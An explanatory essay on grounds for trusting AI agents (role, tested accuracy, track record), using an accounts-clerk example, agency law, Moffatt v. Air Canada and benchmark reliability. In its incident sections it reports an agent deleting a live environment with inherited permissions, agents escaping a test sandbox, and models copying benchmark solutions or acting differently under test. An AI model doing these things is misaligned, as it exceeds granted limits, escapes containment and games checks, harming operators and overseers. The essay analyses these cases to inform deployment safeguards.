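# Should AI agents be trusted because of their role or only on their track record?

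## What trust in an AI agent is and where it can come from

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that produces text and also takes actions through software tools, such as paying an invoice or changing a program's code. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies to questions, an agent receives a goal, works out the steps and carries them out in whatever systems it can reach. Most agents now run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its powers is the deployer. A change to any part of an agent's configuration, meaning its model, instructions, tools, memory and permissions, can change what the agent does.

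Deployers have begun to fit agents into structures built for staff. According to an article in the National Law Review, some employers give agents human names, job titles, company email addresses and places on the organisation chart, and call them colleagues who have completed onboarding. An agent may sit above a human employee on the chart. Because its emails carry a corporate signature and look like a person's, the article raises the legal question of whether the company could be bound by an agent's answer to an employee who asks about medical leave. The article names no employers and gives no count, so it is evidence that the practice exists but little evidence of how common it is. It also defines an agent as a system that decides "without meaningful human oversight", although deployers can still choose how much oversight an agent gets.

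AI agents in software development are also given job titles. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the example of a virtual software company whose agents serve as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester, each passing work to the next. The example is modelled on ChatDev, a research framework in which language-model agents build software by talking to one another. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that names, voices and organisational roles shape what people expect of a machine, and that its outputs can gain authority through delegation and company rules even if it doesn't understand its role as a human would. They present both ideas as open research questions.

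Suppose a company employs an accounts clerk who may pay invoices of up to $5,000 without a second signature. The clerk leaves, and an AI agent takes over the job, the inbox and the login to the payment system. The company must decide whether the agent should have the same power on its first day. The $5,000 limit is the authority ceiling, the most the agent may ever do in the role. Its effective authority is what it may do now, which the company could set at $5,000, $200 or nothing.

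### Trust, trustworthiness, permission and reliance

Here, trust means willingness to let an agent act without checking each action, when one stands to lose something if it acts badly. If a bookkeeper reads every invoice before the agent pays it, the company is not yet trusting the agent with payments. Nor is it if the agent only pays imaginary suppliers in a test system, since nothing is at stake. This follows a standard definition from management research in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, given what one expects of that party. It is also close to a philosophical account in *Caveat usor: Trust and Epistemic Vigilance towards AI* (2023), on which a person who trusts has stopped questioning whether someone or something is performing its function.

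How much evidence trust in an agent requires depends on what happens after the agent acts. Pranav V and colleagues compare two uses of the same software patch, which fixes a failing test. In one, a developer reads the patch before accepting it and will probably catch a mistake. In the other, the agent commits the patch itself, and a subtle error stays hidden until the program fails in use. The second case requires evidence about how bad a failure would be and how consistently the agent behaves, because the agent will make the next decision unsupervised too.

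An agent's trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would make trust in it well placed. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of research from two AI ethics conferences, notes that scholars use the word both for a real attribute of the trusted party and for other people's perception of it. Here it means only the attribute. A company can trust an agent that does not deserve it, or refuse to trust one that does. Since nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) calls trust justified when the available evidence gives good reason for it, which means that justified trust can still turn out badly.

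Permission to act is a setting in the payment system, and it can exist without anyone having decided to trust the agent. The agent might inherit the old clerk's login, with the full $5,000 limit, because nobody changed it. Trust can also exist without permission, as when an owner would let the agent pay but the bank requires a human signature.

Reliance is harder to separate from trust. Manzini and colleagues summarise a philosophical account in which relying on something means predicting its behaviour from past performance, without considering its motives or values. Trust adds an expectation about motives and commitments, so some philosophers conclude that software cannot be an object of trust at all. Manzini and colleagues accept that a machine has no motives that could lead it to betray anyone, but they still use the word "trust" because AI systems are opaque and can depart from what their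 users and makers intended, and so often lack the law-like regularity that reliance requires. A company can rely on a spreadsheet to add a column, but it needs something more from an agent that receives a familiar supplier's invoice with a new bank account number when its instructions do not cover the case.

### Three grounds for trust

The company might give any of three reasons for letting the new agent pay. The first is that it has already decided that whoever holds the clerk's job may pay up to $5,000, and has set budgets, audits and bank controls for the job. Role-based trust is trust that rests on the job and the institution behind it. The second reason is assumed accuracy, the success rate the company expects before anyone has watched the agent do this job, usually based on tests or the maker's claims. The third is the track record, meaning the recorded outcomes of the agent's own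 past actions in the work it would be trusted to do. Earned trust is trust that grows step by step with that record and shrinks when the record worsens.

These grounds have ancestors in the sociology of trust between people. In 1986 the sociologist Lynne Zucker asked how the American economy had produced trust between 1840 and 1920. Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, sets out her answer. Zucker defined trust as a set of expectations that everyone in an exchange shares, and she found three ways in which people come to share them:

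- Process-based trust grows out of past or expected dealings between particular parties, whether they know each other at first hand or by reputation. It does not extend beyond their relationship.
- Characteristic-based trust comes from social similarity. People with the same family background or ethnicity, for example, expect to understand each other.
- Institution-based trust comes from formal structures, such as membership of a profession, banking, bureaucracy and legal regulation. It lets strangers deal with each other, and Zucker argued that the economy came to need it more and more.

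The social psychologist Roderick Kramer made related distinctions between kinds of trust within organisations in his review *Trust and distrust in organizations* (1999). Role-based trust, in his sense, rests on knowing that a person holds a certain role, without any particular knowledge of that person's abilities or intentions. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because they trust engineering. This kind of trust depends on what people believe about how hard it is to enter the role, how those in it are trained and how they are held to account.

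History-based trust comes instead from repeated dealings. A simple rule, which Boyle and Bonacich proposed in 1970, describes its growth: expectations move towards experience, in proportion to the gap between the two. As a formula,

new expectation = old expectation + k × (experience − old expectation),

where k, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the observer learns. Take a manager who expects the agent to get 90% of payments right, and let k be 0.1. After a month in which every payment is right, the expectation rises to 91%. The rule says nothing about where the original 90% came from.

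Role-based trust in an agent derives fairly directly from Zucker's institution-based trust and Kramer's role-based trust, and trust based on a track record derives from her process-based trust and his history-based trust. Assumed accuracy has no exact precedent. The closest is characteristic-based trust, since both infer conduct from what the trusted party is, before it has done anything for the person deciding whether to trust it. But similarity was a basis for trust between people because a shared background suggested shared understandings, which a high test score does not. A test score is more like an examination result, which measures performance on tasks other than the job. A vendor's claim that its product has paid a million invoices also counts as assumed accuracy here, because the invoices were other companies' and the product was quite possibly configured differently.

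In practice, the grounds for trust mix. When an independent body certifies a test score, part of the trust in the agent's accuracy becomes trust in the certifier. Möllering notes more generally that an institution that serves as a source of trust also becomes an object of trust. A company that lets the agent make payments because of the controls around the clerk's post is trusting its own auditors and its bank to notice a bad payment. Möllering adds that the choice is seldom simply between trust and distrust. The trusting party either accepts the assurance it already has or looks for a further safeguard, and it begins to trust when it stops looking for more safeguards.

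### Competence, and whose interests the agent serves

An agent can be very good at its work and still work for the wrong party. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Manzini and colleagues, all researchers at Google, build their account of trust around this possibility. They distinguish competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do what it should, from alignment trust, the belief that it acts in keeping with the user's values and interests. Either belief can be about the assistant or the company that developed it.

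That gives four conditions for a trustworthy assistant. It must be capable of its task and aligned with the user's values and interests. Its developers must be competent to build those capabilities, and they must also have the competence, motives and commitments to align it. Manzini and colleagues describe two ways alignment can fail. It can fail by accident, as when developers train a medical assistant on an internet forum where laypeople swap health advice, and its answers sound convincing but are unsafe. It can also fail by design, as when a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit their tastes, but the developer has built it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access.

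The accounts agent could go wrong in the same way if it paid every invoice correctly but always routed the money through a payment service that earns the agent's vendor a fee. A check for wrong amounts and payees would not catch this. The company may also need to worry about more than one developer, since one firm often makes the model and another turns it into a product.

Manzini and colleagues ask for three kinds of evidence that trust is justified: safeguards in the assistant's design, good practice inside the developer's organisation and oversight by third parties. They concede that such evidence can signal trustworthiness but not prove it. Their argument is philosophical, and they call it speculative because in 2024 they did not think such highly capable assistants existed yet. Researchers have since used the distinction to measure trust. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026),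 a study of an assistant that explains Reddit posts, uses separate questionnaire items to measure whether users think the assistant has their best interests in mind and whether they think it has the expertise to analyse the post.

### The cold start problem

An agent can build a track record only by acting, and it can act only if someone has already given it some power. This is the cold start problem. A new accounts agent has made no payments, so a company that required a record of payments before allowing any could never let it start. The company could have the agent prepare payments for a person to approve, but this would produce a record only of proposals that someone was going to check.

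New employees, like new AI agents, have no record with the company, so employers rely on qualifications, references and probation. Much of this basis for trust comes from institutions. According to *Trust and institutions* (2007), which covers relations between firms, the situations in which institutions can matter most include the early stage of a business relationship and cases where trust must form quickly.

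A new agent differs from a new clerk partly in that the company can copy it, which affects how far such borrowing can go. If an agent misreads a supplier's invoice format, fifty copies of it will tend to misread it the same way, whereas fifty new clerks would make different mistakes. But the company can also learn something about all the copies by observing one, provided they share a configuration.

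An AI agent can also change overnight. A vendor can replace the model, or an administrator can rewrite the instructions, while the agent keeps the same name, role and email address. Manzini and colleagues observe that people who know an older version of an assistant may underestimate what an update has added, including the ability to start a payment. Human clerks change too, but rarely from one day to the next, so an employer does not normally have to ask whether a clerk's past record still applies. A large enough update to an agent could bring back the cold start, because a year of good work may no longer show how the agent will behave.

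An AI agent has no career to lose. A clerk who pays a false invoice on purpose could lose their wages and a good reference, and perhaps be prosecuted. An employer who lets a stranger make payments relies partly on those risks to deter fraud.

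## The case for trusting an agent because of its role

A traveller who fills a prescription in an unfamiliar town knows nothing about the pharmacist but takes the tablets anyway, with good reason. Pharmacists must qualify before they may dispense, which keeps out most people who couldn't do the work. Their training covers the dangerous mistakes, such as combining two medicines that should not be taken together. Rules determine what they may dispense and on whose prescription. A pharmacist who breaks those rules can lose their job and licence, and may be prosecuted. All of this applies to anyone in the role, so the traveller can expect competent service without knowing this pharmacist's track record.

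The case for role-based trust in an AI agent follows the same steps. The company with the accounts agent chose a product for the job and configured it with instructions about invoices, which roughly corresponds to training. It also has rules: the $5,000 limit, a list of approved suppliers and a monthly audit. If those arrangements were good enough for a series of clerks the finance director barely knew, they should be good enough for the agent. Only the sanctions have no obvious counterpart, and most of the dispute is about how much that matters.

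A role can justify trust by showing that its holder is qualified or by limiting what the holder can do. A pharmacist's licence is evidence of competence because only people who passed the examinations have one. A locked cabinet for controlled drugs provides no such evidence, but it restrains careless and careful pharmacists alike. An AI agent's job title is little evidence of competence, since the agent didn't have to pass a test to get it. Limits carry over to AI agents much better, because they don't depend on who holds the role. A bank that refuses payments above $5,000, for example, will refuse them from a person or an agent.

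### Swift trust among strangers

Film crews and emergency medical teams often have to do expensive or dangerous work within hours of meeting, and their members may never work together again. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996) called the trust that forms in such groups swift trust. They argued that members must rely on whatever information they have, and that knowing someone is the anaesthetist matters more than evidence of how careful that person has been, because the role reduces uncertainty sooner. They proposed that trust develops faster when people deal with each other through their roles than as individuals, and that it falls when roles blur or behaviour is inconsistent.

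*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) applies the idea to teams of people and AI systems in disaster response and critical care, where an operator may have no history with the system. The operator then trusts it provisionally, based on cues such as its role and apparent competence, and this trust is fragile.

Research on swift trust supports relying on a role as a sensible way to get started, but it doesn't show that the trust is well placed. The 1996 chapter draws its propositions from earlier literature and doesn't measure how often such trust turned out badly. One proposition also fits AI agents poorly. Meyerson and colleagues expected trust to develop faster where the labour pool is small and the workers are more vulnerable. A likely reason is that people in a small trade meet again, so a camera operator who ruins one shoot will struggle to find another. Some of the trust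 that strangers place in a role depends on consequences like these, which an AI agent doesn't face.

The proposition about blurred roles is more useful to a deployer. Suppose the accounts agent can both pay invoices and add suppliers to the approved list. Most companies would give those powers to different people, so that nobody can invent a supplier and then pay it. Trusting an agent in each role separately therefore gives a company no reason to trust one agent with both.

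### Why deployers reuse existing roles

Roles also have practical advantages. If auditors, managers and the bank know that the accounts clerk may pay up to $5,000, they know what to expect of an agent in that role from its first day. This partly addresses the cold start problem, because the agent can start work without a track record. The company also doesn't have to write a new set of permissions. Many organisations already use role-based access control, in which each role has permissions and an administrator assigns people to roles. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, tells its customers that they will want agents to work with their existing permissions and will not want to build a separate model. It adds that they also need to be able to apply different controls when an agent makes a request than when a developer does.

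Munalingal makes a stronger version of the argument in *AI Agents Don't Earn Trust, They Inherit It*. He is senior vice president for AI strategy at Itential, which sells software for automating computer networks, and he is promoting its agent product. He argues that other vendors build new controls specially for AI, so the customer must trust both an unproven agent and an unproven system for restraining it. Itential's agents instead run under the access rules, password handling and audit logs that already govern the customer's staff. The platform supplies passwords at the moment of use, so an agent never holds one, and an agent connected to a system through a read-only account can only read. The customer's security team then has the simpler task of checking whether the agents really are subject to controls it has already approved.

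Munalingal has an obvious interest in a short security review, and he reports no failure rates or comparisons with other products. His argument about the restraints is still sound, though limited. But his post also says that trust accumulates and that security teams go by track records, which is hard to reconcile with its title. The record he has in mind is the control system's. Ten years of correctly refused requests are good evidence that an agent can't exceed its permissions, but not that it will use them well. The people who set those permissions were probably thinking of human users.

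### What outsiders may assume from a post

Roles matter to people outside the organisation as well. Suppose the accounts agent emails a supplier and agrees to pay within ten days instead of thirty. The supplier can't see the agent's settings, only a company address, a job title and the kind of message that accounts departments send.

The law of agency has long dealt with this problem. In that law, an "agent" is a person or organisation that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Apparent authority, defined in section 2.03, is the power to affect the principal's legal position when an outsider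 reasonably believes the actor has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

Suppose a company appoints a purchasing manager and privately tells her to spend no more than $1,000. A seller who doesn't know about the limit accepts her $3,000 order. If purchasing managers in that trade normally place such orders, the company will probably have to honour it, because it gave her the title and the seller was entitled to rely on that.

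However, the belief that an agent has authority must come from the principal's conduct. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in American federal courts, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent. If the rule applied to software, an AI agent could not acquire a finance director's powers by signing itself "finance director", but a company might well confer them by listing the agent under that title on its organisation chart. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which creates a risk for any company that often adjusts its agents' powers. If the company cut an agent's limit from $5,000 to $200 overnight, a supplier who had not heard could still reasonably rely on the old limit.

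*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that such rules exist to spare outsiders the work of finding out who is ultimately responsible, which makes people more willing to trade. The paper proposes digital credentials that would let outsiders check what an AI agent is allowed to do, so they would have less need to rely on appearances.

Whether apparent authority covers AI agents is unsettled. Kleinberger's textbook *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCS* (2011) says that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as a go-between. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an early version of an article by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, reports an apparent consensus on this point. It also quotes another scholar, Simon Chesterman, who objects that agency law stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble,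 because a principal is not responsible for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. For example, if the accounts agent sold the company's delivery van, the buyer could hardly claim apparent authority, because accounts clerks don't usually sell vans.

Other writers expect outsiders to get similar protection anyway. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies apparent authority to customer-service chatbots by asking what the business led its customers to believe the chatbot could do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will treat an AI system as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer to what the system does. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) is more sceptical about applying the doctrine directly, and uses agency law mainly to list harms that designers should prevent.

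Even where the doctrine applies, it supports role-based trust only for outsiders. The supplier can reasonably rely on the agent's role because the company will be liable if the agent had no power to agree. The company has no such protection, since it would have to pay.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known decision about a company's responsibility for what its software told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid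 $1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

It would be easy to read the result as a case of apparent authority, with the chatbot as a customer-service clerk whose promise bound the airline. The tribunal took a different route. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that:

- the airline owed a duty of care;
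- what it told Moffatt was untrue or misleading;
- it had been negligent in saying so;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement;
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal made no finding that the chatbot was anyone's legal agent or had any authority. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

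The legal ground for liability matters because negligence depends on fault. The tribunal held Air Canada liable after finding that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and another company might avoid liability by showing that it had taken such care. Care is no defence to a claim based on apparent authority, where the outsider needs to show only that the principal caused them to reasonably believe the agent had authority. Air Canada's chatbot only gave Moffatt information, whereas one that granted a discount would have raised the question of authority directly.

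The tribunal accepted something close to the argument from the pharmacist. It found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was less accurate than another, and that customers should not have to check one part against the other. On this reasoning, Moffatt could trust the chatbot's answer because it appeared on the airline's website, without any evidence of how often the chatbot was right. But the decision is weak authority. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow specialists five days after the decision, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) described the decision as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial.

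### Sanctions that do not reach software

The most serious objection to role-based trust is about why organisations can safely give people power. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an employee may be able and formally permitted to do something, yet hold back because it would be wrong in the circumstances. Professional duty, supervision, career prospects and the threat of punishment all help to keep people well within their access rights, so employers can give staff broader powers than they expect them to use.

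The $5,000 limit doesn't stop a clerk from paying forty invoices of $4,900 to a brand-new supplier in one afternoon. The company never needed a rule against this, because almost any clerk would have stopped after the second or third and asked somebody. Giving an AI agent the same limit lets it make all forty payments but doesn't give it whatever would have made the clerk stop.

According to Shajari, some of these controls can become software. The separation of duties can become a requirement for independent approval, written procedures can become rules that a program enforces, and a supervisor can approve actions before they take effect. Professional responsibility, ambition, reputation and punishment have no straightforward equivalent. Shajari also argues that an organisation cannot assume an agent will recognise an exceptional case and limit itself.

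Shajari, an independent researcher with a totaltrust.ai email address, proposes his own authorisation scheme, so he has some interest in finding the existing controls inadequate. But others have similar doubts based on legal theory. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies when one party acts for another, may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further, arguing that an AI agent cannot owe a duty, so the law has to place the duty elsewhere.

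Defenders of role-based trust could answer that developers can train a model to be cautious, so that it does stop and ask after the third invoice. That may be true, but the company would learn it from tests or from watching the agent work. Either would give the company a reason to trust this particular agent that doesn't depend on its role.

A better reply is that the sanctions still bind the company, which can lose money and customers, and the manager who supervises the agent, who can lose their job. This reply is fairly strong for outsiders such as customers. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work, so a customer harmed by a clerk can sue the employer. If courts treat an AI agent as the company's instrument, a customer harmed by the agent is not much worse off than one harmed by a clerk.

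Liability reassures the company much less. It gives the company a motive to control the agent, but somebody still has to notice a bad payment before the money leaves. When a human clerk made the payments, the one person who knew what was about to happen also feared being fired for it. With an agent, the person who fears being fired is a supervisor, who may not find out until the next morning and may be responsible for fifty agents.

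Supervisors also don't always check the work. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to the project's code. The survey came from SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, and a developer who checks nine times in ten would not count as "always" checking. Still, these developers had jobs and reputations at stake and were working with code they said they distrusted. James Andersen, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that developers are under pressure to deliver faster and end up giving the AI too much latitude. Career incentives that are supposed to make supervisors careful can also make them rush.

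Amazon's retail website, which had four severe incidents in one week, may provide an example. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) linked the crashes to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its systems had let an engineering team's user error spread too far. Internal documents at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. If an engineer acted on the agent's advice, as Amazon's mention of user error suggests, then the mistake reached the website despite passing through a person who had a job to lose.

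### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

An earlier incident at Amazon tested inherited trust more directly. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, was interrupted in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had contributed to the interruption, and Amazon publicly disputed the report.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change normally needed a second person's approval,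 but these engineers didn't need it. A senior employee told the newspaper that at least two such outages had occurred, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. So either the engineer approved the change or somebody had configured Kiro to proceed without asking. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false, and later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

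In both accounts, an engineer had broader permissions than they should have had, and an AI tool was working with those permissions. The accounts differ on whether the tool mattered.

According to the Financial Times, Kiro received the operator's power to change a live system without the second approval that normally went with it. A defender of role-based trust can fairly say that the role was badly copied, and that an agent should inherit the restraints along with the powers. But the choice to delete the environment also fits Shajari's objection. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it too, but most would probably have thought about the customers first.

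Amazon's account clears the agent, but it still weakens the case for trusting an agent because of the role it inherits. If the role was wrong before Kiro used it, anyone who relied on that role was relying on a setting nobody had checked. Organisations can go years without trouble from overly broad roles because their staff leave most of the extra permissions unused. An agent that inherits such a role may be the first to use them.

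Amazon is probably right that the permissions would have let any tool cause the problem, but that doesn't show that every tool was equally likely to cause it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though The Decoder's report gives no figures to support this. In its security advice, AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and warns that the effects of misconfigured permissions grow quickly because agents work at machine speed. If AWS is right, a role that is slightly too broad for an engineer could be far too broad for an agent.

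After the interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The change fits either account of the cause, because peer review is also the ordinary remedy for human mistakes, although The Decoder saw it as somewhat at odds with the explanation of user error.

In its published guidance, AWS tells customers that an agent's identity should carry only the permissions its tasks need, not its operator's role, and should never inherit a human's permissions. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* describes how, when an agent works for a particular user, that user's permissions set an upper limit on the agent's, so that no manipulation of the agent can get it data the user couldn't see.

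Kiro's developers follow a similar pattern with their own agent, which investigates alarms on the live service behind Kiro (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). It has read-only access to the AWS accounts it examines, and 96.9% of its actions only read information. In one case it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an early-morning alarm, and the engineer on call decided what to do. The post appears on the product's own blog and is partly an advertisement, but the permissions it describes are much narrower than an operator's. In December 2026, a year after the interruption, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*.

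A role written for an agent can leave out powers that were safe only because a person held them. Whoever writes the role still has to decide how much the agent may do unsupervised, which requires some estimate of how often the agent will be right.

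## The case for trusting an agent because it is expected to be accurate

On the accounts agent's first day, the company can estimate how often it will be right only from tests, either the vendor's or its own. The case for trusting the agent on that basis is that a good test can reveal more than months of watching it work. Suppose the office handles 400 invoices a month, and one in 2,000 is a forgery that copies a real supplier's invoice but changes the bank account number. The office would receive a forgery about every five months, and would need about two hundred years to receive 500. A tester can write 500 forgeries, mix them with ordinary invoices and count how many the agent pays.

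Nobody loses money when the agent pays a forged invoice in a test. The company can also repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's configuration, before the changed agent makes any real payments, whereas a track record would take months to rebuild. The test environment has to be secure. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete their assignment. An agent should be much easier to contain in a test with imaginary suppliers and no outside connections.

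Societies already let people do dangerous things after passing a test. A learner who passes a driving test may drive alone that afternoon, although she has no record of driving alone. Similarly, shops sell thousands of kettles of the same design after a laboratory has tested a few. An AI agent is in one respect more like the kettle than the driver, because testing one copy reveals a lot about others with the same configuration. An agent whose configuration changes would need a new test, just as a manufacturer has to resubmit a kettle after redesigning its heating element.

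The comparisons with a pharmacist and a kettle only partly apply to AI agents. An examiner can ask a trainee pharmacist about a few dangerous drug combinations and assume that anyone who answers well can also count thirty tablets, because in people those abilities go together. They go together less reliably in language models, which can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one, so a test has to check the easy things too. Many professions also require a period of supervised work, which amounts to a short track record. A kettle has one job, and the laboratory can list most of the conditions it will be used in. That is harder for an accounts agent, which reads invoices and emails written by strangers.

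### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Pro is one of the most widely used tests of AI agents that write software. Each task asks the agent to write the code for a change that developers once made to a real project, and hidden tests check whether the new feature works and the old ones still do. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* as the replacement for an older test, some of whose problems models had seen during training. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

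The audit covered the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

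Most of the faults make an agent look worse than it is. Some hidden checks require details missing from the instructions, and some instructions omit a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour. Checks that cover too little are a greater risk to a deployer, because an incomplete fix can pass them. The engineers' most common label was this kind of fault for 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents.

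The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set. Some of those passes may have been incomplete fixes, and others may have been copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

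All this is a reason to inspect tests, not to stop using them. OpenAI says faults are now easier to find because capable models can help look for them. But it still took a special audit to find the problem in SWE-bench Pro, a prominent public test that many laboratories relied on. A vendor's private set of test invoices has probably had much less scrutiny. The company could at least ask to read fifty of them and check whether they resemble the invoices it receives. Even if the test is sound, the agent may not do the same at work, since some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

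### Occasional success and dependable success

An agent's average score can hide how reliable it is. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, shows reliability by reporting the length of task a model can complete at different success rates. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the task takes a person. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

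Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was the highest METR had published at the time, while the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. These figures are no guide to what the newest models can do.

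Few companies would accept four correct payments out of five. METR's curve is logistic, an S-shape that flattens near 0% and 100%. Such a curve through the two published points would reach 95% at tasks of about two minutes and 99% at about seven seconds. Nobody measured these last two figures, and extrapolating that far may be badly wrong. Still, it suggests that an agent with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours may be 99% reliable only on very short tasks.

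The time-horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) gives a range of under two hours to about 21 hours around its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. When it enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, its estimate rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and by 55% for OpenAI's GPT-5, mostly because the tasks had changed. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. It also ran five models in two different software frameworks, and two of the models scored significantly higher in one than in the other. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular framework, and the vendor may have tested the accounts agent with different tools from the company's.

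The kinds of cases an agent gets wrong also matter. Suppose two agents each get 98% of invoices right. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other gets every invoice in dollars right and every invoice in a foreign currency wrong. The company can send foreign invoices to a person and trust the second agent with the rest, but it can't isolate the first agent's mistakes this way. The average also doesn't reflect cost, because a duplicate payment of $40 and a payment of $4,000 to a fraudster each count as one error. A vendor could provide much of this missing information by reporting errors by type and size.

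### Errors over many steps

Closing the books at the end of a month can take an accounts agent a hundred steps or more, and an early mistake can spoil the result. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, then

chance of n steps without a mistake = pⁿ.

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would complete a 100-step job without a mistake about 37% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it would need to be right at about 99.9% of steps.

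The formula leaves out repairs. If the bank rejects a payment because the account doesn't exist, the agent can look up the number again. Mistakes also tend to cluster, which changes the result. An agent that got every step wrong in one month-end job out of a hundred, and every step right in the other ninety-nine, would be right at 99% of steps and complete 99% of its jobs without a mistake.

METR's figures for Opus 4.5 suggest that the simple formula is too pessimistic for software tasks. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same for every minute a task takes a human, 80% success on 27-minute tasks would imply 50% success on tasks of about 84 minutes. METR's estimate was 289 minutes, and the bottom of its range was 110. The 80% figure is uncertain too, so this is only a hint, but success seems to have depended more on which task the model was given than on the number of steps.

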